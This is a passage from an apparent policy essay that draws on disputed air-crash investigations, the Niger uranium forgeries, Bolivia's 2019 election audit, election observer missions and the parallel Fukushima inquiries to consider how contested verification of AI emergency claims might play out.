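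Egypt took part in the investigation, but US officials refused eight of its team's 18 requests for radar data because the data was classified. The Egyptian team thought some radar traces showed fast objects crossing the flight path, while the NTSB and the FAA considered them clutter. The US agencies may well be right, but by withholding the data, the United States prevented Egypt from checking and gave it a reason to keep defending its theory. A government that based an AI emergency claim on secret intelligence would create the same difficulty for its partners.

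The Egyptian team also complained that American officials began talking publicly about a deliberate act less than two days after the recorders were recovered, before any working group had made a proper transcript. The team felt it spent the rest of the investigation arguing against a conclusion the public had already accepted.

David Learmount, who compared the two reports for the magazine *Flight International*, counted 18 possible mechanical failures in the Egyptian analysis, of which the Americans had tried only four in the simulator. The NTSB had ruled out the others because they did not resemble the recorded data. Learmount thought the investigation had not settled the cause of the accident.

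### Flash Airlines 604

On 3 January 2004, a Boeing 737 of the Egyptian company Flash Airlines took off from Sharm el Sheikh at night and spiralled into the Red Sea, killing 148 people. This time Egypt led the investigation. It found no conclusive evidence of a probable cause and listed several technical faults that might have contributed, including a runaway of the trim system for the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft.

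As FlightGlobal reported, the NTSB and the BEA, France's air-accident bureau, both disagreed and had their comments appended. They thought the captain had become disoriented in the dark and steered the aircraft into the spiral himself, and that the co-pilot had taken over too late. The BEA accepted that investigators had not ruled out two of the technical faults, but argued that the crew could have controlled the aircraft even if one had occurred.

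The two sides' views were closer than their verdicts. The head of Egypt's civil aviation authority accepted that the captain may have been briefly disoriented in reaction to something else, and wanted the report to call this a contributory factor instead of a cause. The airline rejected even that. Nobody disputed the recordings, so the argument was mostly about how much evidence investigators need before they name a cause.

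### EgyptAir 804: fire or bomb

An Egyptian-registered Airbus A320 flying from Paris to Cairo crashed into the Mediterranean on 19 May 2016 with 66 people on board. Egypt again led the investigation, and the BEA took part because the aircraft was designed and manufactured in France.

The Egyptian investigators came to believe they had found evidence of a "malicious act" and passed the case to the judicial authorities. In July 2018 the BEA took the unusual step of announcing its own view that a fire had probably broken out in the cockpit, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *BEA Pushes Egypt for Continuation of EgyptAir Flight 804 Crash Investigation* (2018). In a statement quoted by AirlineRatings' *French believe cockpit fire caused Egyptair MS-804 disaster*, the BEA explained that Egypt had not published a final report in which the BEA could set out its differences. This is a serious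 weakness in the right to append a dissent, because other states cannot use that right if the lead state never publishes a report.

More than six years later, the Egyptian Aircraft Accident Investigation Directorate's *EgyptAir A320 Aircraft crash in the Mediterranean* (2024) concluded that explosives had gone off in the galley just behind the cockpit and damaged the co-pilot's oxygen supply, which then fed the fire. A committee set up by the Egyptian judiciary thought that somebody had hidden a device in the catering trolleys. The French explanation is that the fire started without a bomb, in the box that holds the co-pilot's oxygen mask, and that leaking oxygen fed it.

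The most important Egyptian evidence is traces of TNT, which Egyptian forensic tests found on human remains and a second, more sensitive laboratory found again. According to the Egyptian report, the French experts who were there agreed to the second test and raised no objection to the first. The BEA replied that they had attended as advisers and observers, had no power to validate anything, and did not think the results were conclusive. A foreign expert's presence therefore doesn't show that the expert agrees with the results, and it would have been better to record in writing at the time whether the French experts did.

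The two sides also interpreted the smoke alarms differently. The lavatory alarm went off 46 seconds before the one in the avionics bay, which holds the aircraft's computers. Egypt took this as a sign that the fire had started outside the cockpit. The BEA answered that a cockpit fire could have set off the alarms in the same order. The co-pilot had called out "fire" 44 seconds before the first alarm, which seems to fit the BEA's account better, though he could also have seen a fire just behind him.

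France's BEA, which keeps recordings of explosions and missile strikes, wrote that the cockpit microphone would normally pick up a blast in the galley. The Egyptian directorate cited an international manual that says recorders have only rarely given a clue to a detonation. BEA's *Oxygen Fire in Cockpit* (2025) also makes a more specific comparison, referring to several earlier oxygen-fed cockpit fires that had produced a noise similar to the one on this recording.

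But the BEA could not establish what lit the fire. FlightGlobal reported that, of the external causes the BEA tested, only a lit cigarette placed inside the mask box started a fast-spreading oxygen fire, and that the BEA considered this scenario "unlikely but possible". An expert report described in Africanews' *Cockpit fire to blame for EgyptAir crash report* (2022) also left open a greasy substance and a static spark as possible causes. That report found no earlier defect that should have grounded the aircraft, whereas a 2018 expert report had concluded that the aircraft should never have left Cairo.

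A British inquest later also concluded that an oxygen leak was the likely cause, according to BoltFlight's *EgyptAir MS804 Crash Traced to Cockpit Oxygen Leak, Inquest Finds*. That conclusion is useful support for the French explanation only if the coroner worked from separate evidence rather than relying on the French study.

BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320 registered SU-GCC operated by Egyptair* confirms that Egypt consulted the BEA on the draft report and appended the BEA's dissent and fire study, so readers can compare the two accounts line by line. Egypt answered each of the main French objections in a table, usually with the note "No change in the Final report".

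### Do findings follow national interest?

In all three crashes, Egyptian investigators preferred explanations that did not blame Egyptian pilots or engineers, and in two of them the Americans preferred one that did not blame Boeing. After EgyptAir 804, a bomb loaded in Paris would have been a much more convenient explanation for EgyptAir than a faulty oxygen system, because one of its engineers had replaced the co-pilot's oxygen box. A bomb would also have embarrassed French airport security.

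The pattern is suspicious, but a convenient finding can still be true. Cases where investigators found against their own country's interest are more informative. France is the home of Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and French tourists had died on the Flash Airlines flight. The BEA could have embarrassed Boeing by supporting the Egyptian theory of a technical fault, but it sided with the Americans. Its explanation of the EgyptAir 804 fire also went against French interests, because it was unflattering to Airbus.

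After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the NTSB investigated for more than four years and attributed the crash to a rudder valve, although the valve showed no physical sign of having jammed. The Egyptian investigators called this a double standard, since they had at least found damaged parts in the 767. But the Pittsburgh case also shows that the NTSB was willing to blame Boeing.

Investigators also disagreed about the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019. The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopian investigators that Boeing's flight-control software had repeatedly forced the nose of the 737 MAX down, but disagreed with them about the crew's part in the accident and about why a sensor had failed. Ethiopia left the NTSB's full comments out of its final report in December 2022, so the NTSB published them itself.

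FlightGlobal compares the Egyptian disputes with one over a SilkAir 737 that crashed in Indonesia in 1997. The Indonesian investigators recorded an open verdict, while the NTSB insisted that human factors were the cause. SilkAir was Singaporean, so Indonesia had no airline of its own to protect in this case. Some investigators may want more proof than others before they accuse a dead pilot.

National interest therefore seems to influence findings without determining them. It probably has the most effect where the evidence leaves room for doubt, because an investigator who wants to protect an airline can return an open verdict instead of proving another cause. Egypt returned open verdicts for both EgyptAir 990 and Flash Airlines 604.

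### MH17: many bodies against one state

On 17 July 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting separatists backed by Russia. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to lead the investigation but delegated it to the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board worked with accredited representatives from Ukraine, Malaysia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Russia, so the state under most suspicion took part in the investigation.

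In its final report, published in October 2015, the board concluded that a 9N314M warhead, carried by a missile from a Russian-made Buk air-defence system, had exploded just outside the cockpit. Some of the steel fragments in this warhead are bow-tie-shaped, and investigators had found such fragments in the cockpit wreckage and in a crew member's body. The board calculated that the missile had come from somewhere within an area of about 320 square kilometres. It did not try to establish who had fired the missile, because a safety investigation does not assign blame.

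Russian accounts changed several times. Four days after the crash, Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner. In June 2015 Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, said that a Buk missile had brought down the airliner, but that it was fired from near Zaroshchenske, a village the company said Ukrainian forces held. The company first identified the missile as a 9M38M1. On the day the Dutch report came out, it presented the results of its own test explosions, including one beside the fuselage of an old airliner, and argued that the missile was an older model whose warhead contains no bow-tie fragments. The European Union had put sanctions on Almaz-Antey in 2014, and the company was trying to have them lifted.

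A manufacturer's tests can still be useful, and nobody knew the missile better than Almaz-Antey. Its agreement that the missile was a Buk is strong evidence, because it contradicted the Russian government's earlier suggestion. But changing which Buk model it named made Almaz-Antey less credible, because the new model was not linked to the fragments the Dutch had found.

A Joint Investigation Team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated who was responsible. Russia was not a member. In 2016 the team traced the launch to a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, and in 2018 it identified the launcher as belonging to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The investigative group Bellingcat had already connected the launcher to that brigade using photographs and videos posted online.

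Ukraine's membership of the team was an obvious weakness, because Ukraine was a party to the war and Russia was accusing it of the attack. Malaysia also belonged to the team, yet in 2019 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed the team's first charges as politically motivated.

The trial in the Netherlands, unlike the earlier reports, let defence lawyers challenge the prosecution's account and propose alternatives. Four men were charged, and those lawyers represented one of them, Oleg Pulatov. In November 2022 the court acquitted him and convicted the other three in their absence. It accepted that the missile had come from the field near Pervomaiskyi and rejected the launch site that Almaz-Antey had proposed.

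Two international bodies then ruled against Russia itself. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the Chicago Convention, found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022, and it was the first dispute between governments that the Council had decided on the merits. The Council's members are states, so its votes are partly political. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. The judges did not need to establish whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because they considered Russia responsible for the actions of both.

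These decisions are less independent than their number suggests. Neither body re-examined the wreckage, and both drew heavily on what the Dutch board, the joint team and the Dutch court had already established. The decisions show that the evidence held up under several rounds of legal scrutiny, but any mistake in the original forensic work would have affected them all.

Russia accepted none of this. It had vetoed a UN tribunal in 2015, and it withdrew from the ICAO case in 2024. In September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice against the Council's decision. The Kremlin said it would treat the European ruling as void. Russia had taken part in the Dutch investigation, which gave it access to evidence and a chance to comment, but nobody could make it accept the result.

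### Smolensk: a dispute that grew

On 10 April 2010, a Polish air force Tupolev Tu-154 crashed in fog while approaching an airfield at Smolensk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board, including the Polish president, Lech Kaczyński. They were on their way to commemorate the Polish officers whom Soviet forces had murdered at Katyn in 1940. Many Poles were therefore bound to distrust a Russian investigation.

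The Chicago Convention does not cover military or other state aircraft, but the two governments agreed to follow Annex 13. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that serves several former Soviet states, led the investigation, and Poland appointed an accredited representative. In January 2011 the committee blamed the Polish crew. It found that they had failed to divert to another airport and had descended too low without being able to see the ground. It also wrote that the Polish air force commander's presence in the cockpit had put pressure on the pilots, and that he had alcohol in his blood. It found no fault with the Russian air traffic controllers.

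Poland had sent about 150 pages of comments on the draft, and the committee published them with its report. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had called the draft unacceptable. A Polish state commission led by the interior minister, Jerzy Miller, ran its own investigation and reported in July 2011. It agreed that the crew had descended too low and too fast in conditions that hid the ground. But it found that the Russian controllers had wrongly told the crew that they were on the correct glide path, and that the airfield's lighting was inadequate.

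The Miller commission criticised Poland as strongly as Russia. It described serious training failures in the air force regiment that flew the country's leaders. The defence minister resigned on the day the report came out, and the government then disbanded the regiment. The two investigations largely agreed on the physical cause of the crash, and neither found signs of an explosion. They differed mainly over how much responsibility the Russian controllers bore. The second investigation corrected an omission that had favoured the country leading the first, as supporters of second investigations would hope.

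Antoni Macierewicz, a politician in Law and Justice, the party of the late president's twin brother, had long argued that the crash was not an accident. After the party won power in 2015, the defence ministry set up a new subcommittee, which he later led. In April 2022 the subcommittee announced that explosions on board had destroyed the aircraft, and it blamed Russia. In September 2022 the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that the subcommittee had left out results that contradicted its conclusion, including some from an American research institute it had hired. A new government under Tusk dissolved the subcommittee in December 2023.

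Poland therefore had two contradictory official findings, each from a body its own government had appointed. Russia made the suspicions easier to sustain by keeping the wreckage and the original flight recorders, which it said it needed for its criminal case. Polish experts had examined the wreckage in Russia and copied the recordings, but many Poles did not consider this equivalent to having the wreckage and recorders themselves.

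### How common is disagreement?

These crashes are well known partly because investigators fought over them, so they cannot show how often Annex 13 fails. Reuters called the BEA's 2018 statement a "rare criticism of another country's crash probe", according to Enterprise's *EgyptAir MS804 flight crash caused by cockpit fire, say French investigators*. That is a journalist's impression, and nobody seems to have published a count of the final reports that carry an appended dissent. Airliners have several dozen accidents in a typical year, and few of the investigations lead to a public quarrel, so the overall rate is probably low.

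However, the low rate may be a misleading guide to AI emergency claims. Most crash investigations concern a worn part or a hard landing, and no government's reputation depends on the findings. An AI emergency claim usually accuses somebody, often a foreign state or a large company, so it resembles the MH17 case more than most crash investigations do.

The disputed cases also differ greatly in how long they took.

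| Crash | Time from crash to the lead's final report | Latest major step in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 | 2.4 years | Publication of the rival explanations, 2002 |
| Flash Airlines 604 | 2.2 years | Final report with US and French dissents, 2006 |
| Smolensk | 0.8 years | Dissolution of the Polish subcommittee, 2023 |
| MH17 | 1.2 years | Russia's appeal to the International Court of Justice, 2025 |
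| EgyptAir 804 | 8.4 years | Publication of the French fire study's synopsis, 2025 |

The Smolensk investigation was the fastest of the five, producing its final report in nine months, yet Poles were still arguing about the crash more than a decade later. A government that wants emergency powers because of an AI system will expect an answer much sooner, within days.

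## When verifiers disagree, is error exposed or doubt exploited?

An independent check can expose a false claim within weeks and still not change what a government does. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, found that the documents behind an American and British charge against Iraq were forgeries, but the invasion still began 13 days later.

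### The Niger documents

The documents appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The United States obtained copies in October 2002, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to Britain, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence but did not get the documents until February. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a secret paper written that March, notes that the United States expressed concern about their veracity when it handed them over.

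The suspect documents were not very difficult to check. VOA reported that the agency compared their format, contents and signatures with those of letters from Niger's government. Sources told CNN (2003) that the supposed signature of Niger's president on one document was "childlike". Another document, dated October 2000, was on the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s and was supposedly signed by a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were unfounded. Four days later, the CIA wrote that it did not dispute this.

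The war went ahead partly because the case for it did not depend on this one claim. The US and Britain also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, which a separate group of UN inspectors was still investigating. ElBaradei had rejected another nuclear claim, that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, heard him reject it and then repeated it to the Council, according to Democracy Now! (2003).

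No rule made the invasion conditional on what the inspectors found. After the invasion, the IAEA described itself as the only organisation with legal powers to verify Iraq's nuclear activities, UN News reported in *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. Those powers gave it access to sites and people in Iraq, but no control over what the US government did with its findings. On 16 March, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong. ElBaradei had been planning to add inspectors and analysts in the coming weeks, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*, but the UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March.

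Britain instead said that its claim rested on other intelligence, which it did not share with the inspectors. A British inquiry under Lord Butler accepted this in 2004, but the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad since 1991. A claimant whose evidence is discredited can therefore maintain the claim by citing other evidence that the verifier has never seen. A government making an AI emergency claim could easily do the same, giving up a discredited log file and saying that its real evidence is secret.

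### Bolivia's late-counted votes

In Bolivia, the verifier itself made the mistake. A candidate could win the presidency in the first round with more than half the votes, or with at least 40% and a lead of 10 percentage points. On the evening of 20 October 2019, the electoral authority stopped updating its quick count with about 84% of the tally sheets in. President Evo Morales was then ahead by just under 8 points. When the updates resumed about a day later, his lead had passed 10 points, and it was 10.57 points in the final official count.

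The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent observers, said on 21 October that it was deeply concerned about a "drastic and hard-to-explain change" in the trend. Two days later it recommended a second round. As protests spread, the government invited the OAS to audit the count and agreed to treat the audit's findings as binding. That made the OAS something close to a single official verifier. It published its preliminary findings on 10 November and called for a new election. Morales agreed that morning, but the head of the armed forces suggested that he resign, and he did so by the evening.

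The audit's statistical argument was that Morales's share of the vote jumped after about 95% of the votes had come in, and that fraud was a likely explanation. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez reanalyzed the data in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (2020) and found that the jump came from an error by the OAS's analysts. They could reproduce the jump only by leaving out about 1,500 of the last tally sheets. The OAS had also used an unsuitable method to smooth the data.

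Smoothing can create a false jump. Suppose a candidate's share rises steadily, by one point for every 1% of the votes counted. An analyst estimates the share just before the 95% mark by averaging the previous 4%, and the share just after it by averaging the next 4%. The first average is 2 points too low and the second is 2 points too high, so the analyst sees a 4-point jump in a smooth trend. David Rosnick, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, later found that the OAS analysis had also mistakenly sorted the tally sheets' times alphabetically instead of chronologically.

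Two American economists, Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as the OAS by a different method. They compared tally sheets from the same voting precinct that came in before and after the quick count stopped, and found that the later ones favoured Morales. This comparison is better because it sets aside differences between town and country. But Idrobo and colleagues showed that it ignored a strong trend in Morales's favour over time. They also found nearly identical patterns in the previous election, which nobody had contested. Rosnick (2022) concluded that Escobari and Hoover's methods detected fraud even where there was none.

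By September 2020, Idrobo and colleagues could explain most of the shift by each polling place's region and how rural it was. Morales was more popular in places whose results arrived late. In the 2022 version of their paper, which covers four disputed elections, they use the term "early-count mirage" for the mistaken assumption that an early lead will last unless someone cheats.

Escobari and Hoover's analysis and the OAS audit started from the same count and treated a late shift as suspicious, so their agreement is an example of correlated error. It could have passed for independent confirmation because Escobari and Hoover did not work for the OAS and used another method. A government that had asked for a second opinion in November 2019 might well have received theirs.

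### The other evidence, and the date of the correction

The OAS replied that statistics can neither prove nor disprove fraud, and that it had found harder evidence. Its final report in December 2019 described computer servers that the electoral authority had not disclosed, gaps in the custody of election materials, and 226 tally sheets from polling places where one person seemed to have filled in the sheets for several tables. Idrobo and colleagues tested the claims about the voting trend, not these findings.

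Morales had cleared the 10-point threshold by only about 35,000 votes out of 6.1 million, so even limited tampering could have mattered. In an early estimate, Mebane (2019), a specialist in detecting electoral fraud, used a statistical model to look for votes a party had stolen from its rivals or invented for people who did not vote. He found evidence that such votes had not decided the result. The irregularities could still justify distrusting the electoral authority, but that is a different claim from the one the OAS made the day after the vote.

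| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2019 | Election; the quick count stops |
| 21 October 2019 | OAS questions the change in the trend |
| 10 November 2019 | OAS publishes preliminary audit; Morales resigns |
| 4 December 2019 | OAS publishes final audit |
| 7 June 2020 | First version of Idrobo and colleagues' paper |
| 18 October 2020 | New election; Morales's party wins |
| January 2024 | Escobari and Hoover's article appears in an academic journal |
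| November 2024 | Idrobo and colleagues reply to it |

The detailed correction came 210 days after Morales had left office, too late to reinstate him, and it did not end the argument. Five years after the election, *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024), by Idrobo and colleagues, was still rebutting Escobari and Hoover's *Late-Arriving Votes and Electoral Fraud* (2024), published in *World Development*. The New York Times had covered Idrobo and colleagues' first paper under a headline about "second thoughts", and PDRI-DevLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, summarised the Times article as saying that the flawed OAS analysis "helped force out a president".

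Some critics had been quicker, including Rosnick's think tank, which published its objections to the OAS's claim on 8 November, two days before the resignation. But the think tank leaned left and had often defended Morales's government, so his opponents had an easy reason to ignore it. They would have found it harder to dismiss a second observer mission that had checked the same calculation. Anyone could check the trend because the electoral authority had put the tally sheets online, but the OAS's calculations were harder to get. If the OAS had released its data and code with the audit, somebody might have found the sorting error in days. An AI verifier could likewise release its logs and analysis scripts, or give them to another verifier if they are too sensitive to publish.

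### Elections with several observers

Election observation is the nearest thing to parallel verification on a large scale. Kelley (2009) recounts in *The More the Merrier?* that when pressure to invite observers grew at the end of the Cold War, states could not agree on a single verifier and refused to give the United Nations a dominant role, so many organisations now monitor the same elections with equal authority. She sees advantages in this, because one organisation can act when politics blocks another, and organisations that agree reinforce each other. But they differ in bias, skill and standards, and sometimes contradict each other. Election Updates, a blog on voting research, quotes her warning that governments' ability to manipulate observation grows with the number of organisations available.

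Kelley's dataset, the main one on the subject, covers 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had observers, and more than 600 observer missions (*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2012). Daxecker and Schneider's *Election Monitoring* reports that fewer than 20% of observed elections had more than one organisation present before 1990, and more than 60% did later.

How often election observers disagree depends on which elections one counts. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) covers elections from 1990 to 2012 in countries other than liberal democracies, and counts a disagreement when one mission approved an election and another rejected it outright. Missions disagreed in only 9% of the elections that had several of them. But when at least one mission had rejected the election, another approved it 44% of the time. As with air crashes, the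 contested cases are the better guide to AI emergency claims.

Some of the approving missions exist mainly to approve elections. In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) found that the number of high-quality observer organisations has levelled off, while the number of low-quality "zombie" monitors, which validate flawed elections, keeps growing. Azerbaijan had a handful of Western missions at its elections in 1998 and 2000. By 2013 it had more than 20 groups of all kinds, and one research institute interpreted the increase as an attempt to dilute criticism.

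Voters cannot easily tell good election observers from bad ones. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics led by Russia, says it uses the same methods as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose missions are often critical. In E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, an OSCE interviewee joked that if his colleagues started wearing special hats, the CIS would wear them on its next mission. A foreign or expert reputation doesn't resolve this either. Morrison and colleagues cite a survey experiment in Tunisia in which most people trusted observers from the Arab League, whose members were all autocracies, more than European ones. Few people could say how the US testing centre differs from a private evaluator with a similar name, so a sham AI institute would not need to be very convincing to mislead them.

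Reputable observers can be biased too. In *D-Minus Elections*, Kelley (2009) studied 591 missions and found that their assessments reflected the interests of their member states and donors as well as the quality of the election. In her 2012 paper, she found many examples of excessive leniency but no evidence of an organisation inventing fraud, and concluded that the most critical assessment was usually the most credible. That rule was useful for elections, but it would have failed for the late-vote claim in Bolivia, where the mistaken critic was an organisation she had rated as high quality. The rule would be less reliable for AI emergency claims, because a verifier may be under pressure to confirm an emergency as well as to deny one.

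### How each side uses a contradiction

A claimant can quote the findings it likes and leave out the rest. After Kazakhstan's parliamentary elections of 2004, the CIS approved the vote while the OSCE and the Council of Europe condemned it. According to Daxecker and Schneider, the electoral commission's website quoted the head of the CIS delegation at length, but quoted only favourable passages from the critical organisations. Selective quotation of this kind is a form of verifier shopping, and it works even when the report is honest. If a report on an AI incident confirmed the damage but not who caused it, a government could quote the confirmation and omit the doubt about the culprit.

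Sometimes the verifier a government quotes barely exists. Cambodia held an election in 2018 after its government had barred the main opposition party. The European Union refused to send observers, so the government presented some visiting European populist politicians as "EU observers". One told a reporter that he knew nothing about the opposition. Robert Mugabe, by contrast, could present his choice of verifier as a matter of sovereignty. Southern African observers had endorsed his victory in Zimbabwe's 2013 election and Western groups had not, and he said that his country would "abide by the judgment of Africa". A government could similarly announce that it trusts only its own region's AI institute.

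The accused has an easier task than the claimant because it only has to show that experts disagree. Russia could cite the missile manufacturer's tests after MH17, and Egypt could cite its own team's report after EgyptAir 990. A developer accused of causing a blackout could publish one sympathetic laboratory's failure to reproduce the fault. The laboratory might be honest, since an attempt to reproduce a fault is likely to fail if the conditions are slightly wrong. An accused party can also attack the critical verifier directly. The draft paper *Blaming the Refs* lists such attacks and the use of compliant observers as the two main ways governments answer criticism of their elections.

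Either side can also use the contradiction to gain time. An election winner needs doubt to last only until the protests fade or the new term begins. A developer can keep selling its models while asking regulators not to act until the experts agree. A government that already has emergency powers can keep them by saying the threat is still under review.

Who gains from delay therefore depends on the default. A split finding helps the accused if emergency powers lapse unless a verifier confirms the claim, but it helps the government if the powers continue until a verifier refutes the claim. Adding verifiers makes a split more likely, so a legislature that wants several should settle the default in advance, and probably attach a date to it.

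Delay is sometimes justified. A few more months of inspections in Iraq, or a few weeks of checking in Bolivia, would have been worthwhile. Delay does harm when someone prolongs a dispute that more evidence won't resolve, but this is hard for outsiders to prove.

### How the public responds

The evidence on public reactions comes mostly from elections. Morrison and colleagues counted protests, clashes and other contentious events 3 to 30 days after each of 328 observed elections. For an otherwise average election with two observer missions, their model predicts about 12 such events if both missions condemn it and about two if one condemns it and the other approves. In the model, the approval roughly cancels the effect of the condemnation. The result held after controlling for election quality, media censorship and lasting differences between countries.

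This finding rests on few cases, however. Judging by the reported averages, only about 32 of the 504 elections in the full dataset drew an outright condemnation, and observers disagreed about only about 14 of those. Governments that attract friendly observers may also be better at discouraging protest in ways the data do not capture.

Daxecker and Schneider found weaker evidence for a similar idea in elections from 1980 to 2004. They looked at which organisations attended, not what each one concluded. Protests were about as likely after elections with a mixture of critical and lenient organisations as after elections with two or more critical ones. In fraudulent elections, only the critical organisations were clearly associated with more protest, but the estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference between the two groups. In Peru, all three missions condemned the 2000 presidential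 election. Widespread protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori resigned.

Morrison and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in an experiment in Turkey in December 2022. They recruited 583 people through Facebook and asked them to imagine a presidential election ten years ahead, in which one side wins by one percentage point and the other alleges fraud. Missions from the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States observe the election. Some participants read that both missions had found it unfair. The others read that one mission, chosen at random, had found it unfair and the other had found it free and fair.

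| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Change when the observers disagreed |
|---|---|
| The election was free and fair | +0.23 |
| The winner was the rightful winner | +0.22 |
| The losers would be right to protest | −0.34 |
| I would consider joining the protests | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. Whether the imaginary winner came from the ruling party or the opposition mattered more, changing willingness to join a protest by 0.93. The effects on belief were less certain than those on protest and lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. Disagreement may therefore discourage people from acting even if it hardly changes what they believe.

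Only 14% of the participants supported the ruling party, whose candidate had won about 53% of the vote in 2018, so the results mainly describe opposition supporters. The experiment also had no group in which both missions approved the election, or in which only one mission took part. It therefore shows the effect of disagreement compared with unanimous criticism, but not whether one verifier or two would inform the public better. An AI emergency might also frighten people in a way that an imaginary election does not.

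If the effect carries over, contradictory findings might make people less willing to resist emergency powers that rest on a false claim, or less willing to accept a shutdown that a true claim requires.

### The cost of hiding a dissent

A government could publish one finding and keep any disagreement private, which would deny the accused a dissent to quote. This could be sensible for a few hours while verifiers check their facts, but over longer periods it is risky because dissent tends to come out.

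The Niger claim is an example. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in a classified estimate that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious". The public learned of this in July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released parts of the estimate. By then the White House had conceded that the claim should not have been in Bush's speech. Nobody can separate the damage the late release did to trust from the damage done by the failure to find any weapons. But it gave people reason to ask why Congress and the public had not heard the objection when it could still have made a difference. A leaked dissent can be even worse, because the official body doesn't control when it appears or what appears with it, as in the dispute over the 2018 chemical attack at Douma in Syria.

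Experiments on vaccines offer some indirect support for openness. In 2021 the Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. The study tested openness about a product's drawbacks rather than about disagreement between experts, so the result may not apply fully to competing verifiers. But like the Turkish experiment, it suggests that openness about bad news makes people less likely to act now and more likely to believe the authorities next time.

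Verifiers can reduce the immediate harm of a disagreement by saying exactly what they disagree about. In Bolivia, a joint statement could have said that the late shift in votes was probably innocent, that the undisclosed servers were a serious problem, and that nobody had shown whether tampering had changed the result. Morales and his opponents could each have quoted the parts that suited them, but they would have found it harder to ignore the rest. The same format would suit an AI emergency claim, since two verifiers may agree that an attack is under way and disagree only about who ordered it. The government could then cut off the affected systems at once, without waiting for the verifiers to agree on who was responsible.

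## What do parallel inquiries cost in time, staff and access to evidence?

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the plant's operator, the Japanese government, the parliament and a private foundation each ran a major inquiry at roughly the same time. These bodies match most of the kinds of verifier that might check an AI emergency claim. Because the inquiries overlapped, the extra ones added little delay. But they used a great deal of staff and witness time, and one of them could not get any of the operator's evidence.

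On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami flooded the site less than an hour later. Three reactors lost cooling and suffered severe core damage.

### Four inquiries into one accident

Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compared the four reports and how each inquiry had worked.

| Inquiry | Who ran it | Power to get evidence | Interviews or people questioned | Final report |
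|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO, the plant's operator | Eight employees, with seven outside experts reviewing their work | Its own files and staff | About 600 | June 2012 |
| Government | Twelve members appointed by the prime minister | None in law, but the cabinet told everyone to cooperate | Almost 800 | July 2012 |
| Parliament (the Diet) | Ten experts chosen by a panel of legislators | Could ask the Diet to use its investigative powers | Almost 1,200 | July 2012 |
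| Private foundation | Seven members | None | More than 300 | February 2012 |

Budget figures for the inquiries are hard to find, so the number of interviews is the best rough guide to their cost. The inquiries held nearly 2,900 in total, and some witnesses had to tell their story more than once. Naoto Kan, the prime minister during the accident, answered questions from at least two inquiries.

A single inquiry would have taken less time and fewer staff, but many people would probably have rejected its findings. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party feared that Kan's government would use its own committee to blame earlier governments for promoting nuclear power, so it pressed for a parliamentary commission. Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, set up the private inquiry because he trusted neither the government nor the Diet to investigate properly.

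The inquiries also competed for people. Kiyoshi Kurokawa was leading the private commission when the Diet asked him to chair its own, and he left to do so. Nuclear engineers with no ties to the industry were even scarcer. Mitsuhiko Tanaka, a member of the Diet commission, says in *Report on the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation* that it had no expert on nuclear plants. Newspapers called him one, but he had last designed reactor parts about 35 years earlier. The law gave the commission only about six months, which Kurokawa called "a virtual mission impossible".

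To protect its independence, the private foundation took no donations from anyone directly involved in the accident and avoided working with a university, because power companies funded universities. But TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed or release documents, so the foundation relied heavily on the government committee's interim report for its technical account. The two reports' agreement about events inside the reactors is therefore weak evidence that the account is correct.

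TEPCO's outside reviewers added even less. Their chairman, Genki Yagawa, attended none of the company's hundreds of interviews. He had not seen its recording of a teleconference about withdrawing workers from the plant, one of the most disputed events of the crisis. He compared his panel to a private tutor, hired by TEPCO but with no authority over the company.

### Did the earthquake damage the reactors first?

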